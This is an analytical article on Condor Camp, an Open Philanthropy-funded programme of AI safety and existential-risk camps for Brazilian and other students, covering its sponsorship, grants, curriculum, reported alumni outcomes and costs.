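# Condor Camp: introducing Latin American students to AI safety and existential risk

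## Who founded, ran and paid for Condor Camp

Condor Camp ran short residential camps for talented Brazilian university students. It started in 2022 with a broad programme on existential risk and other problems that its organisers thought pressing, then gradually moved towards AI safety. The organisers later took the name Condor Initiative and also held camps under that name for South African and Southeast Asian students in late 2024. The programme had wound down by June 2026.

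An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of the early interest in both came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources and then act on it. Many of its members hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people to grow a research or policy field, and a student camp belongs to its earliest stage. In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit lends a project its legal status and handles the project's money and administration.

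Most of the available information about Condor Camp comes from the people who ran, hosted or paid for it, and they had reasons to describe it favorably. But their accounts mostly agree on dates, roles and sums of money.

### From research project to sponsored project

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who had worked on criminal justice reform, started Condor Camp while he was a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a California nonprofit that does research for funders and charities. His team there was looking for longtermist "megaprojects", which might reduce existential risk on a large scale and would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Condor Camp was much smaller, with 13 students in its first intake. In a profile from November 2022, Araujo said that his work on which megaprojects to put first had led him to think about "scalable movement building" in poorer countries, and that he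 was pursuing this in Brazil and Latin America through Condor Camp. He probably saw the camp as a trial of something that others could repeat elsewhere, though he did not describe it that way.

Araujo writes on his website that he "cofounded" the camp, but neither he nor Rethink Priorities names another founder in their accounts of how it began.

Rethink Priorities made the project a formal part of its work in 2022, when it set up a Special Projects team, an offshoot of its operations department. In its announcement, it listed Condor Camp as one of the team's five incubated projects and described it as "an EA and longtermism training and community-building project in Brazil". According to the announcement, Rethink Priorities' own staff launch an incubated project with the team's support, and when the incubation period ends the project either closes or becomes an independent organisation.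 The team also supports fiscally sponsored projects. People outside Rethink Priorities run these and make the decisions, and they pay a fee for administrative support and financial oversight.

In 2022 Condor Camp was in effect one of Rethink Priorities' own projects, and an employee ran it. That changed in 2023, when Carmen Csilla Medina, whose profile on the crowdfunding site Manifund lists her as director at the Condor Initiative, took over from Araujo. She described the handover in a testimonial on Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, a page written to attract founders to a later incubation scheme. She wrote that the idea began as Araujo's research project and that she replaced him as director "after the first pilot and a year of experiments", with Rethink Priorities staying on as fiscal sponsor. The pilot took place in late July and early August 2022, which puts the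 handover around the middle of 2023 or a little later. Her praise deserves some discount because it appears on a recruiting page (she credits the incubation programme with the camp's "conception, creation, and growth"). But her order of events fits both Araujo's profile and the list of sponsored projects that Rethink Priorities published at the end of 2023, which includes Condor Camp.

Rethink Priorities had announced that its incubated projects would either close or become independent. Condor Camp became only partly independent, because it left the research staff but stayed within the same legal entity.

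Rethink Priorities' sponsorship was useful to a small group working in Brazil on American grants. Sponsored projects shared its tax-exempt status, so they could receive grants that funders reserve for charities, and each had a fixed contact in the Special Projects team. Depending on the project, the team might also do the accounts, employ and pay the staff, handle tax and legal compliance, run hiring rounds and plan events. Rethink Priorities told applicants that it could not write their grant applications or speak to funders for them, so from 2023 Medina and her colleagues had to raise money themselves.

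Sponsorship could also leave a project less independent than the word "external" suggests, even if its director chose the students, speakers and syllabus. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) explains the accounting for sponsored projects through "variance power", meaning that the sponsor legally owns the money and has the final say over its use. Where Rethink Priorities held that power, it treated the project as one of its own programmes and recorded the project's income and spending in its own accounts. The terms of Condor Camp's agreement are not public.

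One of the few other people named is Leo Arruda, co-director of EA Brazil, who lists the Condor Initiative as a former employer and describes its work as "AIS career camps" (AIS is short for AI safety), but does not give his job title or dates. Araujo stayed on as an adviser after he moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He calls Condor Camp an "educational nonprofit", which fairly describes what it did but does not establish whether it ever became a separate legal entity.

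### Whether the sponsorship lasted through 2024

Three documents give conflicting evidence on this. At the end of 2024, the Special Projects team advertised for new clients in Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* and listed six projects it had supported that year. Condor Camp was not among them, but the team called the list "non-exhaustive" and said it had sponsored or incubated seven projects, so the omission proves little.

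Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, is better evidence. It lists Condor Camp as one of nine named projects that the organisation "fiscally sponsored or incubated" that year. An officer signed the return under penalty of perjury, and nobody had an obvious reason to include a small Brazilian camp incorrectly. The tie therefore continued into 2024.

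No public document gives an end date for the sponsorship, so it is harder to tell how far into 2024 it lasted. The audited accounts list the earmarked donations that Rethink Priorities was holding for sponsored projects on 31 December 2024. Eight projects share about $6.56 million, and Condor Camp is not one of them. That is a little surprising, because the camp won its largest known grant that year. The organisers may have spent the money by then or moved it to another body. The grant may never have passed through Rethink Priorities, or it may have carried conditions, in which case accounting rules would have kept the unearned part out of the total.

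### The grants

Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was Condor Camp's largest known funder, with two grants totalling $953,662. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023 for a "summer residential program" at which promising Brazilian students would discuss existential risk. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave another $652,465 for a programme it described in almost the same words.

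Both grants came from Open Philanthropy's budget for Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which is meant to enlarge and strengthen the community of people who work on such risks. Given that purpose, the funder saw the camp more as a way to gain future colleagues than as education for its own sake. The grants were modest by the standards of that budget. In 2025 the same programme awarded BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses on AI safety, $25.6 million over three years, about 27 times the total of Condor Camp's two grants.

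Open Philanthropy "recommended" these grants, and donors provide the money for its recommendations. The donor for the 2024 grant was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Condor Camp* (2024) lists the same $652,465 in the foundation's portfolio.

Dividing $953,662 by the number of Brazilian students would not give a meaningful cost per participant, because the Condor Initiative had other commitments, although the grant descriptions mention only Brazilian students. It put $50,000 into a camp for South African students, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, and some or all of that may have come from the Open Philanthropy money. It also partnered with ML4Good on a ten-day bootcamp in Brazil, a separate course in deep learning and AI governance for people who could already code. It had to pay year-round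 staff and the sponsor's fee, for which Rethink Priorities' announcements give no rate. No public budget splits the grants among these uses, and Rethink Priorities' tax return gives only a combined figure of $6.4 million in direct costs for all the projects it supported in 2024.

The 2022 pilot came before both grants, and the published accounts of it do not name a donor. Rethink Priorities employed Araujo while he ran the pilot, so it paid for at least his time. By the end of that year the project was looking for new money, in the weeks after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a large source of EA funding.

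### The objection to foreign money

A survey of AI safety work in Latin America, written by a Brazilian researcher in June 2026, estimated that Open Philanthropy had given roughly $800,000 in a handful of grants to build the field across the region. That estimate is too low, because the two Condor Camp grants alone exceed it by about $150,000. The survey argues that the region's AI safety programmes depend too heavily on a few foreign donors with ties to EA, and the correct figures strengthen that argument.

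The survey gave two reasons to worry about it. The first is legitimacy. If American philanthropists with a particular outlook pay for nearly every programme, universities and ministries in the region may see those programmes as local branches of someone else's project and avoid them, leaving the field without the permanent local hosts it needs. The second is that a field with one or two donors can collapse when one of them leaves.

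A sceptic could question Condor Camp's legitimacy because an American foundation paid for it on the advice of an American grantmaker, and an American nonprofit administered it. In 2022 that nonprofit openly described the camp as a way to build a movement in Brazil. The idea came from a Brazilian, though, and the movement already had roots in the country. Arruda had co-founded an EA group in São Paulo in 2015, seven years before the first camp. So outsiders did not simply bring the project into Brazil. These local roots do less to reassure a university or a ministry, because a local EA group is not the kind of institution whose trust the survey had in mind, and none of Condor Camp's known grants came from a Brazilian source.

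The best reply to the legitimacy worry is that if Condor Camp had turned down Open Philanthropy's money in 2023, it would have had no obvious replacement. The survey found that the national and state science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico funded AI research in general but had no identifiable budget for AI safety. Larger sums did go to AI projects in the region. The development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business backed LatamGPT, an open language model trained on regional text, but their aim was to give Latin America a model of its own.

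Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that talk of existential risk draws money and attention away from the harm that AI systems already do. On their view, the lack of local funding looks like a reasonable judgement about what the region needs. Someone who thinks the risk is real will instead see a gap that only outsiders were willing to fill. The funding record doesn't show who is right, because the disagreement is about how large the risk is and whether Latin Americans can usefully help reduce it.

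Nearly all the money that Condor Camp is known to have received came through one grantmaker, in two decisions about a year apart. If the grantmaker had refused a third request, the programme could have closed. The lack of local money is, if anything, a further reason to worry about fragility, because a programme with no second source of funds has nothing to fall back on when the first one stops.

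## The first camp in 2022 and the turn towards AI safety

The first Condor Camp was a ten-day retreat for 13 Brazilian university students in late July and early August 2022. Rethink Priorities listed the topics of the camp's seminars and workshops as AI safety, pandemics, biosecurity, global health and poverty, and animal welfare. AI was therefore one of several problems students learned about, and some of the others, such as poverty, were already familiar in Brazil.

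The organisers picked students for achievements unrelated to effective altruism, such as medals at international science and mathematics olympiads. They looked for able students and relied on the camp to interest them in effective altruism. Nobody has published the number of applicants or the stages of selection.

Rethink Priorities surveyed the students before and after the camp and reported that their familiarity with and interest in EA, AI safety and longtermism had risen "considerably". It gave no figures, and ten days of teaching would almost certainly raise familiarity. It also reported that at least seven of the 13 students took up "impactful activities" within three months. Its examples were founding Brazil's first EA university group, at the University of São Paulo, and reaching the final stages of selection for programmes such as Open Philanthropy's undergraduate scholarship. Seven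 of 13 is a high share for a first attempt, but these were early steps, and neither example was work on AI safety.

After the pilot, Araujo set out to keep the alumni involved in EA projects, collect lessons for other training schemes, and plan how the movement could keep growing in Brazil and the rest of Latin America. By the end of the year his team was working with organisers in Colombia and elsewhere. Rethink Priorities reported that the project had secured money from an unnamed funder for more outreach in Brazil in 2023.

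### The second camp, in Oxford

The second camp took Brazilian students to England. Bruno Toranzo's article for the São Paulo university Insper, *Aluna do Insper é escolhida para participar de curso em Oxford*, gave the dates as 24 to 30 July. The year was 2023, since the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university that sent students to the February 2024 camp in Mexico City, called that camp the third.

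Selection had become more elaborate. The organisers first took 35 students from various universities into an intensive week-long online course, where they worked mainly in groups to identify the risks of AI systems. Seventeen then won places in Oxford. One of them, a third-year law student, told Toranzo that her coursework on regulating AI had helped her get in. She had argued that government, companies and civil society should govern the technology together. If she was right and her experience was typical, the organisers now gave some weight to what applicants already knew about AI.

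The camp's public description had also changed. In 2022 Rethink Priorities called it a project for training in effective altruism and longtermism. Toranzo presented the Oxford camp as a course on AI and the future of humanity and did not mention effective altruism.

It is unclear where the pilot took place. A later form lists Oxford, Mexico City, São Paulo and "Aranwa Valley" as past sites, without dates. Oxford and Mexico City hosted the second and third camps, so the pilot may have been at either of the other two. The organisers told donors on Manifund in 2024 that they had run three camps for Brazilian students and some shorter programmes. The remaining site may have hosted one of those programmes or a later event.

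### Why AI took over the programme

AI safety was the main theme in Mexico City. When the organisers sought money for a South African camp later in 2024, they described their whole purpose as reducing the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy still described its 2024 grant in terms of existential risk, so the change probably began with the organisers, although the grant agreements are not public and may contain more detail.

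Araujo gave his explanation in an essay in June 2023, a few weeks before the Oxford camp. He wrote it quickly and in a personal capacity, drawing on Condor Camp and on conversations with dozens of people who ran similar projects in low- and middle-income countries, by which he meant developing countries with practically no AI safety field. He divided the previous year or so into three phases that differed in money, public attention and risk.

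The first phase lasted until November 2022. Funders were willing to pay for experiments, and many projects in poorer countries, including the Condor pilot, started that way. Most people found talk of advanced AI strange, but a clumsy introduction to the subject seemed to risk little harm because most of these countries had no clear route into work on advanced AI.

The argument organisers used was a harder problem. They usually presented AI as part of longtermism, together with pandemics and nuclear war, and appealed to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If those people count as much as anyone alive now, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh large benefits to people today. In a country with widespread poverty, that can sound like asking people to put those who do not exist yet ahead of neighbours who lack a decent school or hospital. Araujo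 noticed that many organisers disliked making this appeal in their local work.

He got around this by talking about how a rare disaster affects ordinary problems. The COVID pandemic had disrupted schools, hospitals and economic growth, and people could see why that mattered without a theory about future generations. He admitted that many projects had also stayed "on the fence" about AI safety and placed it among causes with more obvious local relevance, as he had done more than once with Brazilians. The pilot's mixed syllabus fits that description well.

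The second phase began when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Rethink Priorities had built up Araujo's team largely to work with the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, and had to find other backers for the team's research. Other grantmakers became slower and more cautious for a time, and Araujo guessed that experimental projects suffered most. According to the June 2026 survey of AI safety in Latin America, the collapse also led to cancelled outreach across the region's EA community.

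Araujo wrote that organisers in poorer countries more often had to help with family bills, and that many felt they would get few chances at a career. By the time money arrived, months late, some had already moved on or could not face more instability.

The movement's reputation also suffered, and scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent figures damaged it further. Araujo had heard from Brazil, India and Mexico that professors and other experts were warning newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety work was like a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. He thought the warnings put some people off, though he called this evidence anecdotal and gave no numbers. The effect is plausible, because a student who has spent ten days at a camp has little reason to trust its organisers over a professor, especially in a country with no established researchers in the field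 to give another view.

The third phase started in March 2023. ChatGPT had already made AI a common topic of conversation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, then published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers, and the story brought existential risk into Brazil's national news. Organisers could now raise the subject without a long introduction, and Araujo found people more willing to change careers because of it. He wrote that projects that had covered several causes, including Condor Camp, were moving towards AI safety.

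On this account, the 2022 programme was broad partly because the organisers did not think AI safety could sustain a programme by itself in Brazil, and by mid-2023 they thought it could. That is plausible, but other things had also changed. The collapse of FTX had given any project a reason to distance itself somewhat from EA, and Medina, who became director at around that time, may have had her own reasons for the new focus.

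### The case for recruiting, and its dangers

Araujo thought it was worth recruiting in countries without an AI safety field because talented people there had little exposure to the subject. He also thought early projects would show what worked in unfamiliar places and could introduce the problem to future decision-makers before it became pressing. In 2023 he added that there was some urgency, because many groups were competing to explain AI to the public and to officials, and he wanted people to hear a careful account of the risks before they settled on a worse one.

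But the new attention made mistakes more harmful. If officials or academics first encountered AI safety through an amateurish project, they could quickly turn to one of the many other groups available and might not come back. Araujo called this "poisoning the well". He also worried that governments would treat warnings about powerful AI mainly as a reason to catch up. Brazilian presidents of both left and right had treated environmental protection as a luxury that rich countries could better afford, and they might see AI safety the same way. Even an offer to "bridge the gap" in the name of safety could add to the race between countries.

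He also worried about where recruits would end up. He had recently met people who accepted the arguments for AI safety, left a poorer country to train on a fellowship, and eventually took jobs in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Others had never cared much about safety. At one EA conference, he had at least three conversations with people who wanted to build "AI apps". He conceded that the line between safety and capabilities work is often blurred, but these cases had made him take more seriously the possibility that field-building does harm.

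Condor Camp was particularly exposed to this danger because AI companies want to hire olympiad medallists with an interest in machine learning, and can pay them far more than a safety nonprofit can. The narrower programme probably raised the risk, because students at later camps learned mostly about AI, while students who left the 2022 pilot unconvinced about AI could take up pandemics or global health instead.

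Araujo also feared that recruitment could lower the quality of debate, because more weak research makes the good work harder to find. He cited a well-informed person in the field who argued that candidates for AI safety teams had not improved in recent years, which would be a poor return on all the effort spent recruiting. (He listed, too, the possibility that the most talented students would have found international opportunities anyway.)

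He advised newcomers to start small, by teaching a few colleagues or running a modest talent search. He also advised them to avoid heavy advertising at first and to ask experienced people for criticism before putting much time in. He suspected that organisers in some countries put off asking because criticism felt riskier than it was. In his view, new groups should approach senior decision-makers only once they had a track record and good feedback, and it was usually a mistake to begin with policy research or outreach to policymakers.

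Condor Camp broadly fits this advice, which its founder generalised from the camp. The advice helps much more with amateurish work than with the loss of recruits to capabilities research. A small, well-run course can still train people who go on to build more powerful systems, and criticism from experienced colleagues will not change which employers pay best.

Araujo was unsure of his conclusions. He wrote that organisers should perhaps move faster and accept lower standards, because public interest might fade and whoever spoke first could set the tone, or perhaps stop altogether if field-building speeds up AI capabilities more than it helps safety. He also thought that low- and middle-income countries might differ too much for his advice to apply outside his own experience. When a reader replied that it was late to worry about advancing capabilities, he agreed that the concern was now smaller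 but still held it.

### Present harms and the loss of control

The turn towards AI safety also left the camp more open to criticism from Gebru, Torres and others, who argue that talk of existential risk displaces concern for present harms and serves the preoccupations of Silicon Valley. This criticism is especially strong in Latin America, where public debate about AI is mostly about bias, surveillance, lost jobs and dependence on foreign technology. In 2022 the organisers could have responded by pointing to their sessions on poverty and global health, but they had less of an answer once the camp was mainly about AI safety.

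The June 2026 survey offered a reply based on "gradual disempowerment", an idea that Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. They described a slower loss of control than the sudden takeover by a very capable system that features in many stories about AI. As AI systems improve bit by bit, companies, governments and cultural institutions need people less, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. No single event marks the loss, and each step can look reasonable at the time.

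The survey argued that this should sound familiar to Latin American readers. Writers in the region have long described how countries come to depend on foreign technology and infrastructure until they can no longer make important decisions for themselves. If AI speeds up that process, people worried about national sovereignty and people worried about advanced AI may be concerned about the same danger over different timescales.

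The reply is persuasive about why a Brazilian student might care about both problems. It is less convincing on the charge of displacement, which is mainly about who gets money and attention. A grant for an AI safety camp does not pay for an investigation of a biased hiring system, even if the underlying worries are similar. The two concerns can also call for opposite policies. Someone who fears dependence may want Latin America to build its own powerful models, but Araujo listed a rush to keep up with the leading countries among the dangers of spreading interest in AI.

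Students may not have felt they had to choose between existential risk and other concerns about AI. Toranzo's article about the Oxford camp mentioned disinformation, discrimination and unemployment alongside the possible end of human life, and the law student he interviewed wanted rules that would protect privacy and personal data without halting the technology. He interviewed her before she travelled, so her comments show only what one participant thought before the camp.

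## The 2024 camp in Mexico City and what Brazilian participants did next

The third Condor Camp ran in Mexico City from 10 to 15 February 2024. It had 17 places for Brazilian students, as many as had gone to Oxford in July 2023. The Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) sent seven students and published the camp's dates without the year. The year comes from the dates of a Latin American EA conference that students could attend afterwards. Effective Altruism's *EAGxLatinAmerica 2024*, the official conference page, lists that event in Mexico City on 16 to 18 February 2024.

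### Six days of lectures and career advice

The organisers called their lectures masterclasses. Some covered alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Others covered governance, the laws, standards and institutions that control how companies build and use those systems. Students worked with this material in workshops, and the camps' usual format also included exercises with help from the speakers and short "lightning talks" in which students taught one another.

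Much of the remaining time went to careers. People who worked in the field described their jobs on panels, and students could question an expert during "office hours". This access to experts was probably the hardest part of the camp to get at home. A student organiser in Rio de Janeiro could list only about five Brazilians who did AI safety research full time, so most students had no professor or older friend to ask. The students also drafted project proposals to complete after the camp, which gave them a reason to keep working after returning to their courses.

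The organisers revised the curriculum after every camp and have not published a syllabus, so it is unclear which arguments about AI risk the students heard or how much time they spent on objections. The organisers worried that students might find the ideas "too weird", so they planned to present the subject scientifically and invite criticism at the next camp.

The conference opened the day after the camp closed. According to the organisers' EAGxLATAM retrospective, it brought 253 people to a science museum at Mexico's national university and led to 1,531 new connections, or about six per person. The organisers did not count the Condor students separately. The conference was a sensible next step for a student who had just decided that AI safety might be a career, because it offered a weekend among people already working on such problems. The camp's link to the conference also shows that it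 had kept its ties to effective altruism after its programme came to focus on AI.

All seven FGV students came from its School of Applied Mathematics and held scholarships from its centre for mathematics and science. Taking so many people from one school can help them stay interested, because classmates can encourage each other more easily than strangers in different states. But it also meant that two-fifths of the Brazilian places went to students whom another talent scheme had already found. Two participants from earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator.

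### How the camp was supposed to work

Condor Camp set out a three-step theory of change in its 2024 appeal to donors on Manifund. The organisers would find talented students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear path into it, then inform and equip them through sessions with experts and career coaching. Finally, they would help them "connect the dots" by keeping in touch, pointing out openings and offering some company and accountability, so that the students applied for relevant opportunities within six to twelve months.

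The organisers wrote this plan for South Africa, where a local group was to handle the last step, but presented it as the model they had developed in Brazil. The last step was the difficult one in Brazil. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, the June 2026 survey, found no university laboratory in Latin America that worked on technical alignment. A Brazilian student who wanted to continue had to find a remote programme, go abroad or help build something at home.

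### The reported results

The same appeal gave these figures for the alumni of the Brazilian camps:

| Reported result | Share |
|---|---|
| In an AI safety position | 4% |
| Engaged in AI safety research | 23% |
| Working on building the AI safety community | 25% |
| Shifted towards an AI safety career | 32% |
| Found the camp very helpful for their career | 47% |

The organisers surveyed participants in the third camp after six months and participants in the second after twelve, and 70% replied, which is fairly high for busy undergraduates. Waiting that long was a good decision, because enthusiasm on the last day of a camp is a poor guide to what a student will do the following year. But the organisers published percentages without the number of people they represent, so the 4% in AI safety positions could be one person in 25 or two in 50.

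If the organisers surveyed 17 people from each camp, about 24 replied. In a group of 24, each person is about four percentage points, so 23% and 25% cannot both be shares of that group. The smallest group that could give both figures after rounding is 40 people, with nine making up 23% and ten making up 25%.

The examples of AI safety positions raise the same difficulty. They are a research assistant at GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, and a fellow at SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme for AI safety research. If these were two people, 4% means a group of roughly 50. The three Brazilian camps had 47 places in total, so the organisers may have counted what all their alumni were doing and used the survey mainly for opinions. If so, two people had positions, about 11 had done some research and about 12 were building the community. This is a guess, and it does not fit exactly, since 12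 out of 47 rounds to 26%. Or the number of people who answered may have varied by question.

The categories may also overlap, since a student who ran a reading group and wrote a paper could count under both research and community building. The share of the group active in at least one of the first three categories could be anywhere from a quarter, if they overlapped completely, to 52%, if they didn't overlap at all. "Shifted towards" a career is even vaguer, since it could describe someone who had changed their thesis topic or someone who had only changed their career plans.

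The low figure for positions is only a weak criticism, since the participants were undergraduates and most had probably not finished their degrees. One or two people would also noticeably enlarge a national field of about five. But a SPAR fellowship is a training place, so the number with jobs may have been one or none. The theory of change included a more suitable test for students at this stage, which was whether they applied for relevant opportunities within a year. The organisers did not report how many Brazilians did.

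Opinions of the camp were much more favourable than the career figures. Of those who answered, 76% agreed or strongly agreed that it had contributed to their progress in AI safety, and 87.5% rated the usefulness of its activities at least four out of five in hindsight. The share of all participants who would agree that the camp had contributed to their progress could be anywhere from 53%, if none of the 30% who did not answer would agree, to 83%, if all of them would. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because people who have lost interest in the subject have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

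The figure was 76% for the two cohorts combined and 90% for the Mexico City cohort alone. If both cohorts sent equal numbers of replies, the figure for the Oxford group was about 62%. The Mexico City camp may have been better, or better suited to students who already wanted to work on AI. But the Oxford group answered after twelve months instead of six, so the gap could equally mean that a camp's effect fades. A second survey of the Mexico City group in early 2025 would have helped separate these explanations, but the organisers have not published one.

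### A class at FGV and a student group in Rio

The organisers' most concrete example of later work is a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Two students wrote it and then started a class on the subject at FGV in Rio, which offers a degree in AI. The organisers did not say how many people took the class, whether it counted towards the degree or whether it ran more than once. Even so, a class can reach students who would never apply to a residential camp, and it does not depend on a foreign grant as a camp does.

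There is a much fuller account of impactRIO, a student group in Rio de Janeiro. Students founded it in July 2023 with support from the Condor Initiative, EA Brazil and an international programme for university groups. Its director, whose public profile lists Condor Camp among the programmes attended, wrote a long report on its first year. The group had a good source of recruits nearby, because at least two schemes pay for talented students, many of them olympiad medallists, to live and study in the city.

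The group taught three ten-session courses in its first two semesters, using material from BlueDot Impact. It began with alignment because the organisers knew more mathematics than policy, and added governance and a more advanced alignment course in 2024. Twenty-six people finished at least one course. The director counted nine who had changed their career plans to work on AI safety and two more who had sped up existing plans. About eight members and organisers were highly engaged. These figures also come from an organiser, but they include headcounts, so they are easier to judge than the camp's.

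The director acknowledged that many members did not do the reading. The facilitators had trained to lead discussions and struggled when sessions became technical, and the group lacked experts who could step in. The director also knew of dozens of talented people who were already studying AI or doing research on making it more capable, but said it was hard to persuade them to switch to safety when the university had nobody who could supervise them.

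Then, around the middle of 2024, the university objected to the group's existence and withdrew its support. The director did not name the university, which hoped to become a centre for AI in Latin America, or fully explain its reasons. The group had never become an official club, and the director's advice to others suggests that the problem was paperwork. The organisers thought they had followed the rules, but had assumed that the people they dealt with would inform everyone who mattered. At first the director wrote that impactRIO would need either to get formal permission or to continue outside the university. A revised version of the report described the loss of support as temporary.

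This was a practical example of the weakness that critics of foreign funding had in mind. A campus group needs rooms and loses its organisers when they graduate, while a camp in another country can continue without a Brazilian dean's approval. A similar group at the University of São Paulo, which started at about the same time, already seemed inactive.

### The bootcamp in July 2024

Students who wanted technical training could also attend a bootcamp that the Condor Initiative ran with ML4Good in Brazil from 18 to 28 July 2024. It was open to people from neighbouring countries too. Participants built a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from scratch. They also practised reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones, and tried techniques for looking inside GPT models. Talks and discussions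 covered risk, testing and governance. The course ended with a two-and-a-half-day project and individual career advice.

Teaching, food and lodging were free. Participants paid for their own travel, but could apply for help if the cost would have kept them away. ML4Good has not published results for this course. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there, later told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a typical bootcamp drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places and cost €30,000 on average, or around €1,500 a person. Brazil was one of the cheaper places to hold one.

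The ML4Good bootcamp wanted applicants who already intended to work on AI safety, while Condor Camp looked for able students who were only curious about it. Some people did move between the programmes. Eight members or organisers of impactRIO applied to ML4Good and three got in, as did two other students who had heard about it from the group.

### Whether they would have done it anyway

The organisers' main evidence on counterfactual impact came from asking participants how likely they were to have achieved similar outcomes without the camp. Of those who answered, 82% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The organisers took this to suggest that the camp had a "uniquely significant impact" on career plans.

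The 82% figure is weak evidence for that. The organisers asked the question only of participants in the latest camp, so if they asked just the 17 Brazilians, the 82% was at most 14 people. Those people had to guess what they would have done without the camp, and they were answering hosts who had given them a free trip to Mexico and might help them again. They also could not know which other programmes would have reached them a few months later.

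Answers to a similar question at impactRIO suggest that such guesses can be very generous. The group asked people who had taken its two 2024 courses to compare them with what they would otherwise have done. Eight of the 19 answers rated the course more than ten times as valuable. The courses may well have been good, but students who say this about a series of 90-minute discussions are probably expressing enthusiasm more than making an estimate.

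Araujo's worry that the most talented students would have found international opportunities anyway seems justified for olympiad medallists on full scholarships at a leading university. But it matters more to Condor Camp whether they would have found opportunities in AI safety, and the organisers' plan to reach and select students who were new to the field was a reasonable response. According to impactRIO's director, no other student at the university had known about AI safety before the group began, and students who have never heard of the field are unlikely to apply for a fellowship in it.

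A drawback of the policy is that newcomers are more likely to decide the subject is not for them. The organisers also may not have applied it strictly. The Oxford student who thought her coursework on AI regulation had helped her win a place was not a complete newcomer. By mid-2024, five members or organisers of impactRIO had won places at Condor Camp, as had six other students the group had reached. If all 11 went to Mexico City, impactRIO, which the Condor Initiative had helped to start, supplied nearly two-thirds of the Brazilians there. Some of the five may have joined impactRIO only after the camp, but any who had already taken its alignment course knew the field before they arrived.

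This makes it hard to say which programme deserves the credit. The director of impactRIO attended Condor Camp and four other programmes: a machine learning bootcamp in Cambridge, a workshop on global challenges, a retreat for group organisers and an EA conference in Boston. Each of the five could report the director as a success. For a funder that supports several of them, it is more useful to ask what the programmes achieve together and whether they would still work if one were missing.

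A comparison group would have given better evidence than the 82%. The 18 students who applied to the Oxford camp and took the same online course, but did not win places, could have served as one. If they were nearly as likely as the camp's participants to be working on AI safety a year later, the residential part had added little. The comparison would have overstated the camp's effect somewhat, because the organisers presumably chose the more promising students, but it would have given a rough upper limit. The organisers have published nothing about what the 18 did next.

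They also did not report how many alumni had gone into work that makes AI more powerful, the outcome that had worried Araujo. MATS, a larger programme that trains alignment researchers, published such a count and later corrected it from five to three because two of the people had not completed the programme in the period it covered. Condor Camp's participants included mathematicians and medallists, so its own count would matter about as much as the 4% who had found positions in AI safety.

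## The camps in South Africa and Singapore, and the end of the programme

The organisers published their Brazilian results to support a request for money to repeat the camp in South Africa. They held that camp in November 2024 with 24 participants, and a shorter one in Singapore was due to follow in December. The South African camp is the only one for which the organisers published both a budget and a list of expenses. They also reported its results in enough detail to calculate the number of participants behind most of the percentages.

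### Why South Africa

In the Manifund appeal, Condor Camp argued that AI safety recruiters had neglected talented people in Africa. The organisers hoped to start local work, bring new perspectives into the field, and connect the African and South American communities. Those reasons would apply about equally to Kenya or Nigeria. South Africa's advantage was probably AI Safety Cape Town, a local group that could support the students after the camp.

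The budget included $5,500 for a South African organising team. The team took on more of the logistics than planned because one of Condor's own staff left.

The appeal listed five ways the camp could fail. Students might find the ideas too weird. The organisers might miss the best candidates, so they planned to advertise at leading universities and had asked recruiters from similar programmes for advice. Students might leave interested but then do nothing, so the organisers proposed small project grants and support from the Cape Town group. A programme built for Brazilians might not suit South Africans, so local advisers would help adapt it. Finally, the participants might have found the field without help, which was why the organisers wanted newcomers.

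The organisers' list of failure modes does not include Araujo's worry that recruits might end up making AI more powerful. They said the list gave only some of the most important ones, so they may have discussed it elsewhere. The worry applied in South Africa too, because one of the two examples they later gave of programmes participants had applied to was a fellowship at Anthropic, which does safety research and also builds some of the most powerful models.

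### What the camp cost

The plan was for 22 students to spend seven full days with four international and two local speakers, three volunteers and four organisers. The organisers estimated the cost at about $70,000. They had committed $50,000 and asked donors on Manifund for another $25,000, which would have covered the rest of the cost and most of a $6,000 reserve.

According to Medina's account on the site, the appeal raised $656, less than 3% of what she had asked for. The camp went ahead anyway. Donors had some reason to expect this and hold back, since the organisers had already promised two-thirds of the money and had a large grant from Open Philanthropy that year.

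Afterwards Medina reported a total of $61,004 and wrote that the costs had been "significantly lower" than planned. But the items in her list add up to $66,436. The first four come to $61,008, $4 more than her total, so she probably left the smaller items below them out of the total by mistake.

| Item | Planned | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Venue, lodging and meals | $32,000 | $37,853 |
| Travel | $14,000 | $10,955 |
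| Speakers and local organisers | $12,500 | $10,900 |
| Materials, merchandise and photographer | $2,200 | $1,300 |
| Insurance | $1,500 | not listed |
| Project grants after the camp | $8,000 | not listed |
| Staff lodging, equipment, survey and other costs | not listed | $5,428 |
| Sum of the items | $70,200 | $66,436 |

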